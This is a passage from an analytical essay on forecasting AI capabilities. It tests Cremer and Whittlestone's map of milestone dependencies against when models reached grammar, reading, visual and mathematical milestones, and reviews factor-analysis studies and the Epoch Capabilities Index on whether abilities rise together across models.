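The number of arrows depends on how finely the list divides abilities. Learning from changing data and continual learning are so similar that Cremer and Whittlestone give the same reason for both arrows. If they are counted as one ability, flexible memory has four outgoing arrows in this part of the map instead of five. Symbol-like representations, by contrast, combine three milestones (representation, variable binding and disentanglement), so this candidate has the arrows of all three. Using different names for the same limitation therefore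 affects which milestones count as canaries.

The explanations are also stronger than the definition of an arrow requires. By definition, the arrow between flexible memory and continual learning means only that progress on flexible memory makes continual learning more likely. But Cremer and Whittlestone write that a system "must" be able to store, retrieve and modify old data to learn continuously, which would make flexible memory a requirement. If a machine learned continually without flexible memory, their explanation would be wrong, though the arrow could still be correct.

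### When machines reached four milestones

Researchers already had tests for four of the milestones: grammar, reading comprehension, visual question answering and mathematical reasoning. The order in which machines reached them depends heavily on the choice of test.

Grammar is the limitation for which it is easiest to say when AI overcame it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI asked people whether GPT-3 or a person had written short news articles, and they were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Frequent grammatical mistakes would have given GPT-3 away, so it had largely mastered English grammar within months of Cremer's last interviews.

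Machines may have reached human-level reading comprehension in 2018 or much later, depending on the test. In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft narrowly beat the human score on a test of questions about Wikipedia passages. The experts Cremer interviewed after that still listed the ability as missing. The milestone includes following themes and relationships between characters in long stories, which a short passage can't test. In *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Marzena Karpinska and colleagues tested something closer to this by giving models recent novels and pairs of similar claims about them, one true and one false. GPT-4o, the best model tested, judged both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs, although human readers found the task easy. Much stronger models have appeared since, so machines may well have reached this milestone in 2025 or 2026.

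Visual question answering raises the same difficulty. *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (2021) reported that an Alibaba system scored 81.3% on a standard test of short questions about photographs, compared with 80.8% for people. But *Vision language models are blind* (2024) found that leading models still often failed to tell whether two circles overlapped.

In mathematics, Google's Minerva solved about half of a set of school competition problems in 2022. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics had solved about 40% of the same set. These problems required only a final answer, but the milestone includes finding proofs. Two Google DeepMind systems found proofs in 2024, when they reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard a year later.

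If we date the milestones by the earliest tests, their order is reading comprehension, grammar, visual question answering and mathematics. Reading comprehension moves from first to last or nearly last if we use tests closer to the milestones' definitions. Common sense would be just as hard to date, as the dispute over the Winograd test showed.

### The proofs of 2026

By 2026, AI systems were far better at mathematics than the average adult. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI published in September. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

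One famous proof is little evidence of how broad an ability is. A larger experiment followed in October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the 372 are about 9% of the total. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

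In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) explains that the model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Few people could follow this work, and even fewer could produce it. A computer has checked the proof of the main result.

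Continual learning lagged well behind. Models began to gain from practice at Epoch AI's board game only in the second half of 2026. The lag is consistent with the map, on which mathematics depends on symbol-like representations and continual learning depends on flexible memory. But the order of the four tested milestones can't confirm or refute the map, because Cremer and Whittlestone name no arrow between any two of them and don't list reading comprehension or visual question answering among the abilities that either canary would help with.

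A better question is whether symbol-like representations came before grammar and mathematics, and the answer depends on what counts as such a representation. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning recovered much of a sentence's grammatical structure from the internal activity of BERT, a Google language model. If this counts, the representations appeared before GPT-3 and the mathematical results, as the arrows suggest. But representing grammatical structure is part of knowing grammar, so we can't tell from BERT which ability led to the other.

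If the milestone instead requires explicit symbols, such as the shorthand that GPT-6 Astra invented for games in 2026, machines reached it after mastering grammar and earning gold-medal scores in mathematics, which is the reverse of the order the arrows suggest. Cremer and Whittlestone gave no test for symbol-like representations, so both readings are possible.

### What a wrong order would refute

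Suppose machines have a 20% chance each year of reaching milestone A. Their yearly chance of reaching milestone B is 10% until they reach A, and 30% afterward. B will come first about 29% of the time. If B does come first, that shows A isn't strictly required for B, but it isn't evidence against an arrow from A to B. B would come first just as often if A had no effect on its chance, because the arrow makes a difference only after machines reach A.

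How soon B follows A is more informative. When machines reach A first, they reach B within three years 66% of the time if the arrow is real and 27% of the time if it isn't. A short gap therefore makes the arrow more plausible, but it is weak evidence because faster progress on every ability at once would also shorten the gap.

In their 2021 paper, Cremer and Whittlestone also allow a canary to be a bottleneck, a milestone that machines have to pass to reach an important later one. A wrong order would be more damaging to this kind of claim, because a single machine that reached the later milestone by another route would disprove it. They accept that they could only find out how accurate the method is by using it and tracking its predictions. That would require a test for each milestone and a time limit for each arrow, and their map has neither.

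Experiments can test an arrow without waiting to see how AI develops. Researchers can test the arrow from flexible memory to brittle environments by changing only a system's memory. ARC Prize did almost exactly this with Astra, which scored far higher in the games when it could keep its earlier reasoning. The games are less brittle than a real kitchen because they show clearly when the player has won, but the result is good evidence that the arrow is real and strong.

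More storage didn't help every model in Epoch AI's board game. This fits the definition of flexible memory, which includes finding and reusing the right information as well as storing it.

The arrow from flexible memory to continual learning is weaker, because the word-counting spam filter and Henry Molaison's mirror tracing are both cases of lasting learning without flexible memory. Flexible memory may still make continual learning much more likely in systems that do complicated jobs.

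## Whether abilities rise together across AI models

Cremer and Whittlestone's arrows concern what happens over time. A quicker way to look for shared problems is to compare many AI models. If weak causal reasoning and poor recombination have the same source, models that do better at one should do better at the other. Researchers have run the same tests on dozens or hundreds of models to see which abilities rise and fall together.

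### From correlations to factors

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line trend. It is 1 if they rise together in a perfectly straight line, 0 if there is no straight-line trend, and −1 if one falls in a perfectly straight line as the other rises.

Suppose many models take tests in physics, translation and programming, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. We first rescale each test so that its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1. The total variance is then 3. The three tests are interchangeable here, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3 (the squares of the weights must add up to 1). The variance of the weighted sum is

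(1/3) × (1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.8) = 2.6

because each of the three pairs counts twice. This sum, the first principal component, carries 2.6/3 = 87% of the total variance. If the tests had been unrelated, it would still have carried 33%.

Factor analysis instead starts from the hypothesis that each score is a hidden factor multiplied by a number called a loading, plus a remainder specific to the test. With one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so each loading in the example is √0.8, or about 0.89. The factor explains the square of the loading, or 80% of the variance. The first component explains more because it also includes part of each remainder, so percentages from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

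### What the studies found

Early studies found that abilities tend to rise together across models, though the models they covered are now obsolete. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed 29 models, including several sizes of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance.

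Models trained to follow requests (instruction tuning) tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but worse on language modeling (−0.50). This is evidence against a single ability underlying all performance. However, both correlations are very uncertain because there were so few models, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly.

Later studies found a more dominant general factor. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight tests. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. Within a family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Ruan and colleagues also used simple tests of models weaker than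 GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do at tasks requiring a series of actions.

The largest sample came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many models there are slightly modified copies of others, so Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, reduced an initial 3,862 to 591. Scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. One general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with the usual 40–50% in people. The figures are not fully comparable, because people get tired and usually take shorter tests that cover a wider range of abilities, which can lower the correlations.

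Ilić and Gignac predicted that the AI models' abilities would also form four smaller groups familiar from research on human intelligence. The statistical model they used to test this gave impossible results, including negative variances. They found only one smaller group, which combined knowledge with reading.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models and again found a single factor. It argues that many popular tests measure much the same thing and proposes new tests of more basic abilities.

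| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors explain 82% of the variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component carries nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor explains 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor explains 75% |

The number of factors a study finds depends partly on which tests it includes. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of predicting or judging text, and these made up most of their language-modeling factor, so a study without such tests could not have found that factor.

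### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this pattern to rate models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark, or standard test, a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. The common-sense test WinoGrande sets the scale, with D = 0 and α = 1. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60, which gives a predicted WinoGrande score of 83%, about four points below its actual score. GPT-5's estimated capability is 2.65, which gives a predicted score of 93%.

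Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, but their predictions were good for benchmarks with plenty of data. The capability numbers also closely tracked METR's time horizons.

For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It can also calculate a model's score from a single field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software engineering. These differences are small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

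Claude's strengths and weaknesses follow a pattern across generations. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have been better at software engineering than their overall scores suggest. Claude has been worse at math than those scores suggest, but that gap may be closing.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a general component explained about half the variance in the data. The second component was only just large enough to distinguish from noise. Models ranked high on it if they were good at computer use and office tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, and the bottom five were all OpenAI models.

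### Scores that keep abilities apart

These studies describe how AI models differ from one another, and models may differ from people in other ways. Many models have done well on graduate-level science questions that most people find nearly impossible, but poorly on simple visual puzzles that most people find easy, so no single scale of ability can represent both people and these models.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of an educated adult. It compares models with people in ten separate areas, each worth up to 10 points out of a total of 100.

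| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled, but long-term memory and speed didn't improve. A forecaster who looked only at a general score could easily have missed this.

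A total score can also hide a serious weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything from one session to the next is generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. Such a system would score 90 if it got full marks in the other nine areas.

By late 2026, leading models could improve at a board game by keeping notes. That might earn them some points for storage, but Reynolds regards external retrieval as a way to fake persistence. The test of performance is how well the notes work over months on the job.

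The ten areas come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed largely by factor analysis of how people's scores vary. The theory may not divide up AI abilities well. Ilić and Gignac also took their four predicted groups from it, and their models didn't fit those groups.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues rated individual questions on 18 scales of what they demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or working out what someone else is thinking. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike the results of a factor analysis, this measure doesn't depend on which other models are included. They tested 15 models and found that knowledge depended heavily on size, while models trained to reason had a clearer advantage in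 reasoning. But the scales can't measure an ability that none of the questions require, such as remembering a lesson for a month.

### Why a common factor need not have a common cause

Expensive hotels tend to have softer beds, better breakfasts and thicker towels than cheap ones. A factor analysis of hotels would find a strong general factor because hotels differ in how much money they spend, but improving the breakfast wouldn't soften the beds. AI models differ in much the same way, since developers who can afford larger networks usually also have more data and more staff to improve every ability.

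Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of model size from the correlations among 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that a model's number of weights predicted. Most of the correlation remained, and it could come from differences in training data, since Kearns controlled only for the number of weights.

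Kearns also argues that the general factor in such studies largely reflects model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. When Kearns included size and stretched out the scores near 0% and 100%, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But stretching the scores without including size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The split is therefore weak evidence about size, though it shows that whether a single factor dominates can depend on how researchers scale the scores.

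A wide range of release dates has a similar effect. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 within a category. It warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. METR's measurements, for instance, cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Opus 4.5 would beat GPT-2 at almost everything.

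A general factor can arise even when there is no general ability, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 80 of them. Two tests will share about 64 skills, so their correlation will be about 64/80 = 0.8. With three such tests, the first component would account for 87% of the variance, as in the earlier example, even though improving any one skill would hardly affect the scores.

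Developers' choices also affect whether abilities rise together. Epoch AI's analysis of Claude describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

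Epoch AI takes Claude's mix of abilities as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' spending on specialized training data to be stronger evidence. But developers might buy such data even if the data also improved other abilities.

Published scores are also selective. Epoch AI warns that developers may train for well-known benchmarks and report the results that make their models look good, so it runs some tests itself to reduce the bias. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave no result for GDPval, a test of economically valuable work.

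Factor analysis can detect only abilities in which models differ, and this is its biggest weakness for judging the objections. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores have no variance, and the test's correlation with other tests is undefined. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero on long-term storage. The objections are about abilities that current methods supposedly can't produce at all, so a factor study is most likely to miss the deficits most relevant to them.

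An ability can also go unmeasured because there are too few tests of it. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to rate models in that field, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*. Tests also stop distinguishing between models when they become too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so a better model could score at most two percentage points higher.

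A high general score doesn't guarantee competence at office work either. The models that Hong found unready for Epoch AI's office tasks included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index.

### Changing one ability at a time

An experiment could show much more than a correlation. Researchers could make two copies of the same pretrained model, then train one to recombine familiar parts and the other on something unrelated, using the same amount of training and computing power for each. They would then give both copies new tests of causal reasoning, long tasks and learning from few examples.

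If the first copy ends up 30 points ahead at recombination but only one point ahead at causal reasoning, improving recombination would do little for causal reasoning, even if the two abilities had a correlation of 0.8 across public models. If the first copy scored higher on every ability, a common cause would be more plausible. But the training examples might have taught several skills separately, so the researchers would need to improve recombination in a second way and see whether the other abilities improved again.

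Some experiments come close to this design. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network learned to combine new words but still failed on longer sequences, which suggests that the two problems are at least partly separate.

In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere studied the effects of including computer code in pretraining. Compared with training on text alone, adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%, while programming performance rose as much as twelvefold. The code therefore improved other abilities, but much less than it improved programming.

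How a model acquires an ability also affects what else improves. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight model only on mathematics. When they used reinforcement learning, the improvement carried over to other subjects. When the model learned by imitating worked solutions, it got better at mathematics but often lost some of its general ability. Both methods improved mathematics, so that improvement alone can't explain the gains in other subjects. Two abilities may therefore rise together or diverge depending on the training method, even when the model's size stays the same.
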